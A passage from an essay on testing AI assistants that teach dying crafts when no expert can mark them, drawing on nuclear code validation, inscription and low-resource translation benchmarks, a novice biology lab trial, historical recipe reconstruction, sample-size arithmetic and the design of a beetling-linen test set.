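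Testing a model on experts' records works only if the model has never seen them, the records include outcomes, and the products they describe resemble the ones learners will make. Few archives meet all three conditions. Many workshop notebooks record recipes and hours but not whether the product was any good.

### Nuclear weapons after the last test

The fullest precedent comes from the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, but it has measurements from more than a thousand earlier tests. The laboratories use these measurements to check their codes, the computer programs that simulate how a weapon would perform. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports interviews that he and Graham Spinardi held with weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. One designer told them that nobody used a new code until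 it had predicted the results of previous tests.

*How Archival Test Data Contribute to Certification* (Mortensen, Scott and Colgate, 2003) explains how Los Alamos checks its simulations of a particular weapon against past tests. The designers choose past tests relevant to the weapon, simulate each one, and compare the results with the measurements made at the time. Some simulations don't reproduce every measurement, and the designers have to judge whether the mismatch matters. They must then convince a group of colleagues that they understand how the weapon works, which generally takes years.

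This is a weaker test than the one with the covered ledger, because the designers can look up the old results and adjust the code to fit them. A code with enough adjustable numbers could match every past test and still be wrong about the next one. *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025), a technical assessment from Livermore, reports progress on this problem. In the testing era, designers often had to adjust a code differently for different tests of the same family of designs. Today they check one simulation against all the tests in a broad category, often with no significant adjustment between tests. This is better evidence because a single setting has to fit many results, but no single approach yet fits the whole archive.

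A match can also be a coincidence. Most of the measurements add up everything that happened during the explosion, so several explanations can fit the same total. One designer warned MacKenzie and Spinardi that each explanation might look fine in some circumstances and be completely wrong in others, and that nobody would know which were which. Codes sometimes gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. Similarly, an assistant that had learned that heavy cloth often fails might correctly predict that a buyer rejected a roll, without detecting that its edge was dry.

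### Who knows when to distrust the code?

The designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they also needed judgement, meaning a feel for what would work and which parts of the codes to trust. One of them had tried to put this knowledge into a secret textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that there were about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another's figures came to about seventy. Younger designers asked senior colleagues with test experience to confirm their simulation results, so only a small group could check the work, and nobody new could join it after testing stopped.

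In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers died without passing on their tacit knowledge, nuclear weapons could in effect be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to go through something like the original process of invention. Their best evidence was that Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American bomb and still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain's project to copy the same bomb also took longer than the American one, even though several British scientists had worked on the American one.

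There is evidence against the stronger claim that the knowledge could vanish for good. MacKenzie concedes that other countries' first nuclear tests all seem to have succeeded, mostly without much personal contact with earlier designers. Livermore's first two tests failed even though its staff could read Los Alamos's documents, but the staff had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. The Soviet effort also had to build a whole industry in a country devastated by war. The history better fits the view that documents alone leave years of relearning to do.

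The more useful part of the interviews for an evaluator concerns a pause in testing between 1958 and 1961. Designers relied more on their codes during those years, and some senior staff left towards the end. One interviewee remembered that people started to believe their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, the laboratories ran an underground test of the effects of ageing and found that they had severely underestimated these effects, which threw doubt on many weapons in the stockpile. Earlier tests had presumably used fairly new weapons, so a code could have matched all their results without anyone discovering the error.

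In only three years, confidence had grown while the designers were getting no new evidence. MacKenzie expected a permanent ban to have a stronger effect, partly because computers could by then display simulations as convincing pictures. In 1993, when 22 current and retired staff met to discuss the future of Los Alamos, one predicted that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, especially their own designs. Another senior figure at the laboratory imagined a team noticing, twenty years later, that a stored weapon had changed in appearance. The team would call the laboratory to ask whether the weapon was still safe and would still work. They would then have to judge whether they could rely on the answer, much as the learner with the creased roll does.

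### The case that confidence has been kept

In September 2025, Mark Schneider argued that American weapons had become less reliable over thirty years without tests, and compared the policy to putting aircraft into service without flying them first. Miller's main reply was that certification never relied on tests as much as outsiders suppose. There were too few tests for statistics, and very few weapons in the stockpile were tested in anything like the way the military would use them. Experts always certified weapons by weighing tests together with calculations, other experiments and safety margins.

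Miller argues that the experts now have much better tools. Supercomputers are about ten million times more capable than they were thirty years ago, and laboratory experiments can measure many effects of ageing directly. The most persuasive example is a puzzle from the 1960s, when simulations of past tests seemed to violate the conservation of energy. The mismatch stayed in the archive for decades until, after testing ended, scientists explained it with better theory, better simulations and new experiments. So old records can do more than confirm what people already think.

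Miller also says the method is valid only as long as any changes stay well within the range of past tests and leave sufficient margins. Most work since 1992 has stayed within that range, but the laboratories are starting to consider designs that differ from tested ones in some details. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* points out that refurbishing ageing weapons also changes them, whereas an alternative plan would have replaced them with identical copies. In the article, designers at Livermore say they have great confidence in the stockpile, partly because they agree so closely with one another. Their agreement is weak evidence, because they use the same codes and the younger designers learned from the older ones.

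Everyone in this dispute has had something to gain. Before the ban, designers who stressed the limits of their codes were often arguing for more tests. The laboratories' work now depends on funding for the programme that replaced testing, and Schneider accuses them of having a vested interest in it. The archive can't settle the dispute either, because, as Miller acknowledges, nobody has tested any of the weapons in its current aged state, though experiments on the aged materials fill part of the gap.

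### Hiding letters that survive on the stone

Historians who study Roman inscriptions have a large archive, but the people who wrote it are long dead. Many of the stones are broken, so scholars have to guess the missing words. Google DeepMind's Aeneas, a model released in 2025, suggests text for the gaps and estimates where and when each inscription was carved. Its developers tested it by hiding letters that still survive and comparing its suggestions with the original text, so no expert had to mark the results.

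For gaps of up to ten letters, the correct text was among the model's top twenty suggestions 73% of the time. This is useful to a historian who can dismiss most of the twenty at a glance, but would be much less useful to a learner at a beetling machine who couldn't tell which of twenty fixes to try.

The dating test compares the model's dates with ranges that historians assigned. The model came within about 13 years of those ranges, but few stones carry a date, so the ranges are often expert opinions. The historians and the model could both be wrong if they shared a mistake about the style of lettering in one province. Evaluators should therefore report the dating and masked-letter results separately, because only the masked-letter test can reveal historians' mistakes.

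Artificial gaps may also be easier to fill than real ones. Thousands of Roman tombstones open with the same dedication to the spirits of the dead, and a model can fill a gap in that phrase without understanding the rest of the inscription. Real gaps are often at the edge of a stone, with text on only one side, or where somebody chiselled out the name of a disgraced emperor. The evaluator can make the test more realistic by copying the shapes and positions of real gaps.

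Masking would also work on a mill ledger that recorded no outcomes. The evaluator could hide the number of hours or the amount of starch and have the assistant fill it in. Like the test on Sam's decisions, this would show only whether the assistant had learned the mill's habits.

### Translating Kalamang from a book

Researchers have closely studied the same problem in languages with few speakers. Kalamang is a recently documented language that was absent from the models' training data. It has a grammar book of about 500 pages, written by a linguist, and a few thousand sentences with English translations. The benchmark *Machine Translation from One Book* gave models the grammar and tested them on sentences whose translations they had not seen. The results suggested that a model could learn to translate a language by reading about it.

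*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) examines which parts of the book had helped. The researchers separated its translated examples from its explanations of grammar, then tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, on 100 withheld sentences. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much a translation overlaps with the recorded one in its letters and words.

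| Material given to the model | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The examples made up less than a fifth of the text but accounted for most of the gain. Translations into Kalamang were slightly better with the whole book than with the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues found that the number of words from the test sentences that appeared in the prompt could explain the difference. They found no evidence that the model had used the explanations to translate. A small translation program trained on the examples scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

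They found all this out without a speaker of the language, by removing part of the material and measuring again. An evaluator could do the same with a guide to beetling, removing the explanations and keeping the worked cases. But the overlap score penalises correct translations that use different words, and the researchers considered it infeasible to engage proficient Kalamang speakers, so nobody could say whether a score of 34 meant a clumsy but usable sentence or nonsense. For earlier work on Gemini, Google had someone who wasn't fluent in Kalamang rate both the model's translations and their own, which Aycock and colleagues thought might have biased the ratings.

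They also scrambled recorded Kalamang sentences and had the model pick the original from each pair. This test needs no Kalamang speaker, although they admit that some scrambled sentences may be grammatical too. In English, Gemini was right at least 99% of the time. In Kalamang, it did poorly when the only change was to swap two neighbouring words, whichever parts of the book it was given. An evaluator could similarly swap two steps whose order matters in an old account of beetling and see whether the assistant detects the change.

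### What speakers add to the score

Kanuri, spoken by about 9.7 million people in and around north-eastern Nigeria, has few digital records but plenty of speakers who can check a translation. Shaw, Mee and colleagues could therefore repeat the Kalamang experiment in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) and have people judge the translations. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a dictionary and either a complete grammar or only the grammar's translated sentences. Native speakers compared the model's Kanuri with a native translation and chose the more natural sentence. To check the meaning, native speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original.

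A score of 100 on the researchers' scale means that the judges chose the model's version as often as the native speaker's. For general sentences, GPT-4.1 scored 29 for meaning and 15 for fluency when it had only the translated sentences, and 21 and 9 when it had the full grammar. A linguist who did not know Kanuri, working from the same books, scored 27 and 12. These differences are within the margin of error, but all the scores are low. Even the best score for meaning, 35 on sentences about health and humanitarian aid, means the judge preferred the model's version in only about 18% of pairs.

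The choice of test sentences made a large difference. With translated sentences to learn from, GPT-4.1 had an overlap score of 33 on simple sentences from a Kanuri language course but only 19 on the longer general sentences. Examples in grammar books tend to be short and tidy because authors write them to illustrate points of grammar. If an evaluator holds some back as a test, the model will probably look better than it would to a nurse using it to write a leaflet. Records of beetling may have the same bias if the beetler wrote down a few clear cases for an apprentice.

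Checking was imperfect even with native speakers, who disagreed about which translations were most natural, partly because of dialect. In one example, the English word "toad" was translated back into English as "frog" from the model's version and as "salamander" from the native speaker's. A judge who saw only the English would have blamed the native speaker for an error that may have been introduced in the translation back.

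Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages*, studied Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt, which have good dictionaries and grammatical software but little text. A linguist read 816 English translations by the model Qwen3.8-27B and accepted those that kept the meaning. The model got 13 of 272 sentences right without help, 43 when the researchers put dictionary entries and grammatical analyses in the prompt, and 55 when it could look things up itself. Adding the material to the prompt made no difference for Udmurt, whose dictionary has no English translations, so the gain apparently came from the dictionary entries.

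The help also changed the kind of mistake the model made. Without it, the model often invented an unrelated sentence, such as one about a sunset instead of a man collapsing. Many of the sentences it wrote with help were nearly right, which can be worse for a reader who can't check them. In one, a man who "did not hide his hatred from anyone" became a man who never showed his anger.

Automatic overlap scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the linguist's verdicts across languages and methods. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen point out that this correlation doesn't show how reliable the scores are for individual sentences. An evaluator without a linguist could have used the scores to choose the best method, but not to tell a user which translations to trust. The verdicts also come from only one linguist, who judged one model's translations of 68 sentences from a single text.

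Who can mark a translation also depends on its direction. The linguist marked each translation into English against an English version of the same sentence, so a careful reader with no Komi could have done much of the marking. That reader couldn't have marked translations into Komi, where many outputs were in the wrong language and some repeated the same words endlessly. An evaluator of a dying craft should likewise choose predictions that an outsider can mark. For example, an outsider can check the records to see whether the buyer returned a roll, but only a beetler can tell whether the assistant has described the feel of the cloth correctly.

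### When the model has already seen the answers

A withheld record is no use as a test if it was in the model's training data, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose a test uses 100 ledger entries, and the model was trained on a local history book that printed 30 of them. If the model recalls all 30 and correctly predicts 60% of the other 70, it scores 72% instead of 60%. The evaluator can detect the problem by scoring published and unpublished entries separately, but only if someone knows which entries were published.

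Records that exist only on paper make good tests because a model is unlikely to have trained on them. Nobody had digitised the Kanuri grammar, a 1981 book, until Shaw and colleagues scanned it and corrected the text by hand, so they could be fairly sure that GPT-4.1 had not seen it. Unscanned notebooks in a mill office would be better still. But an evaluator can easily lose this advantage by publishing the test. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen released their sentences with the English translations, so others can repeat the work, but later models may train on them. The evaluator of a small craft may never find another ledger, so it would be safer to publish a few sample entries and keep the rest offline.

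Entries can also leak information about one another, as Sam's decisions about a single roll could. If the note for 12 March mentions that the buyer sent back last week's roll, it reveals the outcome for that earlier roll. When testing the model on a roll, the evaluator should therefore show it only entries from before that roll.

### Cases that never reached the archive

People record some cases and not others. Suppose a mill tries a new starch recipe for a season and beetles 100 rolls, of which 40 come out well. The beetler writes up 36 of the successes but only 12 of the 60 failures, because people don't like reminders of spoiled cloth. The ledger has 48 entries and shows a 75% success rate. An assistant that recommends the recipe with 75% confidence would seem perfectly calibrated against the ledger, but learners who followed its advice would spoil 60% of their rolls.

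Invoices for raw cloth might show that the mill had started 100 rolls. The evaluator still wouldn't know how the 52 missing rolls turned out, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 36%, if they all failed, to 88%, if they all succeeded. That range is too wide to mark the assistant against, but it shows that the 75% figure is unreliable.

The nuclear archive is also selective, though for different reasons. A designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule. According to Miller, the most serious questions in the testing era were about whether new designs would work, while today's are mostly about ageing and refurbishment. An evaluator could therefore have a thousand honest records but few that bear on a user's question today.

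Ledgers also record only the results of remedies that people tried. Suppose Sam found a drying edge on 30 rolls, rewound 28 of them and sprayed the other two. If an assistant recommends spraying all 30, the evaluator can check that advice against an outcome for only two rolls. Even those two may mislead, because Sam might have sprayed only when the edge was barely dry. Withheld records are therefore better for testing predictions about what people did than for testing advice to do something else.

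### Columns that nobody filled in

The hardest errors to find involve something important that nobody wrote down, like the impurity in Fogbank. Suppose every roll in the ledger had starch from the same supplier, and nobody recorded the supplier's name because there was never any reason to. An assistant could predict 90% of the withheld outcomes and still give bad advice to a learner who buys starch elsewhere.

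Weapons makers know this problem well. According to one account that MacKenzie quotes, when a factory makes an old design again, batches of material can differ, vendors can go out of business, substitutes are never exactly equivalent, and new people may do the work. By the same account, the makers had never known enough about every detail to specify everything that might matter.

An evaluator can look for signs of a column missing from the ledger by dividing the records into blocks instead of picking test cases at random. The assistant might study the rolls from the 1960s and predict those from the 1980s, or study one mill and predict another. If it gets 90% right within a decade and 65% across decades, something that the ledger doesn't list has probably changed. It could be the starch, the flax, the buyer's standards or the beetler. The evaluator might find the cause in old invoices or letters.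 If not, somebody will have to run tests with new rolls on the engine.

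## Can the finished work serve as the test?

Running new rolls on the engine would be an outcome test, which measures the result of following advice, regardless of how the advice reads. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an assistant can teach people to make a garden riddle (a coarse sieve), and no sieve maker is available to mark its answers. The evaluator recruits 40 beginners, gives them all the same wood, wire, tools and web access, and randomly chooses 20 who may also use the assistant. A week later, a helper who doesn't know who used it measures the gaps in each mesh, loads every sieve with wet soil, and gives the ones that hold to gardeners to use for a season.

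Nobody in this test has to know how to make a sieve. The test can also catch mistakes that a whole trade shares, such as overlooking the impurity in Fogbank. Drawing lots matters because the people who choose to use an assistant may be more motivated or better with their hands than those who don't.

Testing the finished work measures the assistant and its user together. In *AI Chair 1.0* (2024), the writer James Bridle describes giving ChatGPT a list of scrap wood and asking how to turn it into a chair. Bridle followed the instructions as literally as possible, and the chair holds a person's weight, although its 4 mm plywood seat creaks and gives. Bridle would have used thicker wood, so a carpenter judging only the written instructions might have rejected a seat that has worked so far. But Bridle had made chairs before and decided where to put the twelve screws. A beginner following the same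 instructions might have built a chair that collapsed.

Bridle also tried two smaller models. According to *AI Chair 1.1*, their instructions sounded as if they should make a chair, but mixed up the materials and measurements so badly that Bridle could only sketch very loose interpretations. Trying to draw the object exposed the problem without the need to build it.

Aalto University's *CRAFT BOT*, inspired by Bridle's chair, set out to design and build a small Finnish cabin. Its author, Luka Piskorec, reports thirteen experiments in which a language model wrote code to draw buildings in 3D software. The model assembled coherent structures but mostly failed to detect its own geometric errors, so a person had to find them. Piskorec plans to build one design as a scale model. The project's listing for Dutch Design Week in October 2026, Piskorec's *CraftBot*, also describes only digital designs.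 Neither account reports a finished cabin, so there is no outcome to judge yet.

The choice of users can greatly change the result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which pools experiments on people working with AI, found that the best predictor of whether AI helped was whether the person or the AI did better alone. People with AI far outperformed people without it when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. A sieve test on beginners would therefore be weak evidence of how much the assistant helps an experienced basket maker.

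### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind involved hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could help untrained people acquire skills that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave each person four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the web with AI tools blocked.

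The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks without teachers or written procedures. Couriers collected and mixed the two groups' samples, so the staff who measured the results couldn't tell who had used a model.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from models making success about a quarter as likely to making it 2.6 times as likely.

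The group with models succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 40 if models made no difference. That passes the conventional threshold of one in 20, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends one in 200 for new claims. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

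The participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for measuring their work. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because videos can show hand movements instead of just describing them.

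Experts' predictions were not much better. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that, for the three central tasks, the forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without, both far too high. The organisers had been even more optimistic when they decided how many people to recruit. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

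### What the written tests had suggested

Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to one of the trial's organisers, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026). In Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices without them. The people and tasks differed from those in the laboratory trial, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 isn't an exact measure of how much less the models help in a laboratory. But anyone who had seen only these results would have expected a much larger benefit there.

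Part of the explanation may be that novices don't get the best out of a model. In the Scale Labs study, models alone often beat novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph could have shown the model what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the questions in most biology tests and use the correct technical terms. A novice may not know those terms, which question to ask next or when an answer is wrong. Trained scientists may also get less help at the bench. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

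In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to check whether the models had enough knowledge and the novices lacked the manual skill. One task began with choosing materials and a method, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

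But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Of the 48 people who failed, 31 had a faulty plan, though some of them might have lacked the manual skill to succeed with a good one. The models had often given incorrect advice.

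A spoiled roll of linen would be just as ambiguous. The evaluator should therefore keep the learner's conversation with the assistant and a record of what the learner did, so that somebody can tell whether the damage came from the advice or from the way the learner did the work. Evaluators can also use those records to check later models with little extra work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the 2025 models' mistakes, although only another trial could show how much more the newer models help.

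### Remaking objects from an old manuscript

Trying out instructions can also show how much a text leaves out. In the 1580s, an anonymous author in Toulouse compiled a manuscript on casting metal, making pigments, imitating gems and much else. Nobody alive learned these methods from him. The Making and Knowing Project at Columbia University has been following his instructions since 2014.

The project's founder, Pamela Smith, could not tell from reading alone whether the manuscript's author had practised the techniques or only collected recipes. In *Historians in the Laboratory*, Smith (2016) describes working with the silversmith Tonny Beentjes to cast metal lizards from real ones. Their first lizard was badly flawed, but their castings improved with experience, and Smith became certain that the manuscript accurately described how people made such casts in the sixteenth century. If they had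 stopped after one attempt, they might have blamed the text for flaws caused by their own inexperience.

A good cast shows that instructions can work, but not that anyone followed them at the time. The lizards' feet are better evidence that someone did. Taape, Smith and Uchacz explain in *Schooling the Eye and Hand* that the maker has to pin the animal to a clay base, and the pins leave small bumps on the finished metal. Some sixteenth-century lizards in museums have the same bumps, which a viewer could easily overlook or mistake for casting faults.

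In other trials, the students learned the meaning of words that a reader could repeat without understanding. The manuscript's author says to moisten moulding sand so that "it gives a good hold, nevertheless coming apart easily", but doesn't specify how much liquid to use. The students learned to squeeze a handful and check that it kept its shape but crumbled when they prodded it. The author also warns that a blue pigment "dies" if a painter grinds it too much, and the students saw it turn a dull grey. When they washed a burn salve of wax and linseed oil, the clear yellow mixture swelled into a thick white cream.

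An evaluator could use such discoveries to test an assistant by asking it to predict what will happen to the salve, then making some to check. These results are now public, so a recipe that nobody has tried recently would be safer. The evaluator could also give half the students the manuscript alone and the other half the manuscript with the assistant's explanations, then compare their casts.

The students had only a semester, so they aimed to show that a process could work and rarely had time to repeat it. They also used pure modern chemicals and propane torches instead of old materials and a charcoal forge. As with Fogbank, purer ingredients can spoil the result. For a similar reason, the food historian Ken Albala rejects any adaptation of old recipes. Other historians recommend getting a simplified version to work first and then restoring the original conditions one at a time, which makes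 it easier to find the cause of a failure. It also helps to publish failed attempts, as the project did for a medal mould in *Casting in Frames* (2020).

### How many attempts does a test need?

We can't tell from one good result how often an assistant's advice works. If its instructions produce a good bell only 30% of the time, the first bell may still be a good one. Ten good bells in a row would be much stronger evidence, because an assistant with a success rate below 74% would manage that less than one time in 20.

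Comparing two groups takes many more attempts. Suppose 60% of learners succeed without the assistant and 80% succeed with it. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing a real one. The number of attempts they need in each group is then roughly

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two success rates, and 7.85 comes from the two accepted risks. For 60% and 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 attempts per group. Telling 40% from 80% takes only about 20 per group, but telling 70% from 80% takes about 290. With the stricter threshold of one in 200, telling 60% from 80% takes about 133.

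The table applies the requirement of 80 per group to four crafts. The figures for a single attempt are invented, except the time on the beetling engine.

| Work | One attempt | 160 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Garden riddle | 1 day and £30 | 160 days and £4,800 |
| Beetled linen | 140 hours on the engine | About nine years on one engine |
| Small bell | 2 weeks and £3,000 | 320 weeks and £480,000 |
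| Thatched roof | 6 weeks and £30,000 | 960 weeks and £4.8 million |

A bell trial would be expensive but possible, because a foundry could cast several bells at once and melt down the failures. A thatching trial would need 160 roofs, and homeowners are unlikely to lend them to beginners. Learners could thatch small panels instead, but 80 panels by one learner would be closer to one attempt than to 80, because they would share that learner's habits.

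An evaluator can use fewer attempts by measuring quality on a scale instead of recording only success or failure. For example, a microphone can show how far each bell is from its intended note. If the errors are normally distributed, detecting the same improvement takes about 45 measured attempts per group, compared with about 80 pass-or-fail attempts. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used such a scale. Researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and had them make the same program run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

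One failure is sometimes enough to reject an assistant's advice. If a bell cracks and a metallurgist finds that the assistant recommended the wrong alloy, nobody needs to cast more bells to test that recommendation.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and occupied four people for over a year. The organiser writing for METR argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money, and that adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. But four leading models came out during the trial. If a thatching trial took several years, hardly anyone would still be using the assistant it tested by the time it ended.

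### Results that take decades

A new thatched roof may look sound and keep out the rain for years before a mistake shows. An evaluator who can't wait that long has to measure something else now that should predict the later result.

Accelerated ageing exposes a sample to harsher conditions so that it deteriorates faster. Suppose a chemical change in a varnish doubles in speed with every 10°C. Keeping a sample 40°C hotter than normal makes the change 16 times as fast, so 15 months in an oven have the same effect as 20 years on a wall. The calculation works only if heat speeds up the process that would cause the failure. Damp straw rots largely because of fungi, and an oven would dry the straw and could kill them. A badly laid straw roof might pass the test because the oven had prevented the rot.

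Smaller pieces save time and material but have similar limits. Gao (2025), in *Reconstructing Heather-Reinforced Earth*, followed the Toulouse manuscript's recipe for an earth wall on a small scale to see how soil, water and heather behaved. A small block can show whether the mixture holds together, but not whether a full-height wall would survive twenty winters.

Early progress can mislead too. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step than of the group without. The exception was the final step of one task. If the researchers had measured only the intermediate steps, they would have reported a consistent benefit and missed the lack of a clear difference in finished work. The early lead might still have turned into more completions if the participants had had more time. People with models also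 requested their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Even a fairly good stand-in measure means that a trial needs a larger sample. Suppose an evaluator pulls on the straw in new thatch to see whether it stays put. In this invented example, old records show that 80% of roofs that lasted had passed the pull test when new, but so had 40% of roofs that leaked early. If 60% of one group's roofs will last and 80% of the other's, the pass rates will be 64% and 72%. The real difference of 20 percentage points becomes a difference of eight points in pass rates, which takes about 530 roofs per group to detect. The assistant might also recommend packing the straw so tightly that it passes the pull test but stays damp. Passing would then no longer predict whether a roof lasts as it did in the old records.

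### Qualities that only a trained eye recognises

A meter can measure the sheen of beetled linen, but there is no obvious instrument for measuring whether a tailor would accept a faint mark near the edge. An evaluator could show several tailors pairs of unlabelled lengths of cloth, one from Smyth and one from a learner who used the assistant, and ask which they would buy. If they chose the learner's cloth about half the time over many pairs, it would be good enough for those tailors when they judged it, though they might miss a fault that appears only after years of wear.

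Blind buyers' standards also depend on their experience. Britain's papermakers noticed that newer moulds were worse because they had used the old ones. Someone who took up papermaking after Ron MacDonald's death might think the newer moulds were perfectly good. As a craft declines, its customers can lose the ability to notice poor work, which makes a test that relies on them easier to pass.

Making things can restore some of that ability. Taape and colleagues found that even brief practical experience helped people notice traces of how others had made an object, such as the bumps on the lizards' feet. People who take part in an outcome test may therefore become better judges of the craft while supplying data about the assistant. Taape and colleagues warn against mistaking this skill for real expertise, since a semester of casting isn't enough to train a goldsmith. The learners would still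 need good and bad examples to compare with their own work, such as a box of old linen with each piece labelled with whether the buyer kept it.

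## How should the last experts' time be used to build a lasting test?

A beetler has to label that box of linen while one is still available. Suppose Sam and a second beetler, Ann, will retire soon and can each spare 20 hours. An evaluator wants to use those 40 hours to build a test that other people can use after they retire. The case is invented, and so are its numbers, except those taken from a source.

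Having Sam and Ann grade several assistants' answers to hard questions would use up their time very quickly. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business experts graded six models' long answers to 413 management problems. An expert needed about five hours to grade the six answers to one problem. At that rate, 40 hours would cover eight questions, or four if both beetlers graded every answer. The grades would also apply only to the assistants they had graded. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that adding newer models becomes harder as an organisation loses access to its experts.

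The evaluator should therefore spend most of the time on questions with fixed answers, which somebody else can mark later.

| Task | Hours for both beetlers together |
|---|---|
| Rating 90 learners' questions by the harm a wrong answer would do | 3 |
| Interviews that supply test items and the reasons for the answers | 12 |
| Answering all 60 finished items separately | 8 |
| Repeating 20 items and judging 10 calibration samples | 2 |
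| Discussing the items they disagree on | 4 |
| Marking 80 of an assistant's free-text answers | 8 |
| Reserve | 3 |

The evaluator writes up the items, takes the photographs and does everything else that doesn't need a beetler.

### Choosing the questions

The questions should come from learners, because experts tend to ask what interests them. The evaluator could collect them from letters to the mill, recordings of beginners' classes and conversations with assistants. Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, plans something similar for a translation test in Oshiwambo, a group of related dialects that over a million people speak in Namibia and Angola. Of the test's 600 English sentences, 180 will paraphrase messages people sent to a WhatsApp assistant. No user will supply more than three, so that no one person dominates the test.

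Arnal and colleagues selected for difficulty instead. Their experts rewrote each problem or its marking criteria until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the criteria on average. This took about 30 attempts per problem, which is more than Sam and Ann have time for. Selecting hard problems leaves room for strong models' scores to differ, but a score on the test probably understates how well a model handles ordinary management questions.

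They should instead rate each question by how much harm a wrong answer could do. Suppose 80% of learners' questions are routine, and a mistake wastes about an hour. The other 20% concern a roll on the engine, where a mistake can waste 140 hours. If the evaluator chose 60 questions in those proportions, only 12 would be about rolls. A better test would have 24 routine questions and 36 about rolls, with the score adjusted for the changed proportions.

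An assistant might get 22 of the routine questions and 18 of the high-stakes ones right. Its raw score is 67%, but weighting the results by how often learners ask each kind of question gives 83%. For every 100 questions, its mistakes would waste about seven hours on routine matters and 1,400 hours on ten spoiled rolls. Another assistant could also score 83% with mistakes only on routine questions, so the evaluator should report the expected loss as well as the percentage.

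### Items that a stranger can mark

In 20 of the 60 items, the assistant sees photographs of two pieces of cloth and has to say which is sound. Sam chooses the pieces by handling them, preferably from rolls for which the mill's ledger records what happened to the cloth. Ann then tries to pick out the sound piece from the photographs alone. If she can't, the fault doesn't show in a photograph, and it would be unfair to expect the assistant to see it. An assistant that guesses would get about ten of these items right, and would get 15 or more right only about one time in 50.

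Another 16 items describe a situation and ask what to check first, and 12 ask when to stop or give up on the cloth. The assistant has to produce these answers itself, because the models in the Igbo test were much better at recognising a right answer than at giving one. Sam and Ann list the wordings they would accept and the near misses they would reject, so that a museum volunteer could mark the answers.

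For the last 12 items, the right answer is "it cannot be told from this". Some can use the photographs that Ann could not judge. Others leave out a fact that the answer depends on, such as whether the creases in a roll have dried. For each item with a missing fact, the evaluator adds a matching item to the rest of the test that includes the fact. Otherwise an assistant could do well on this part of the test by always asking for more information.

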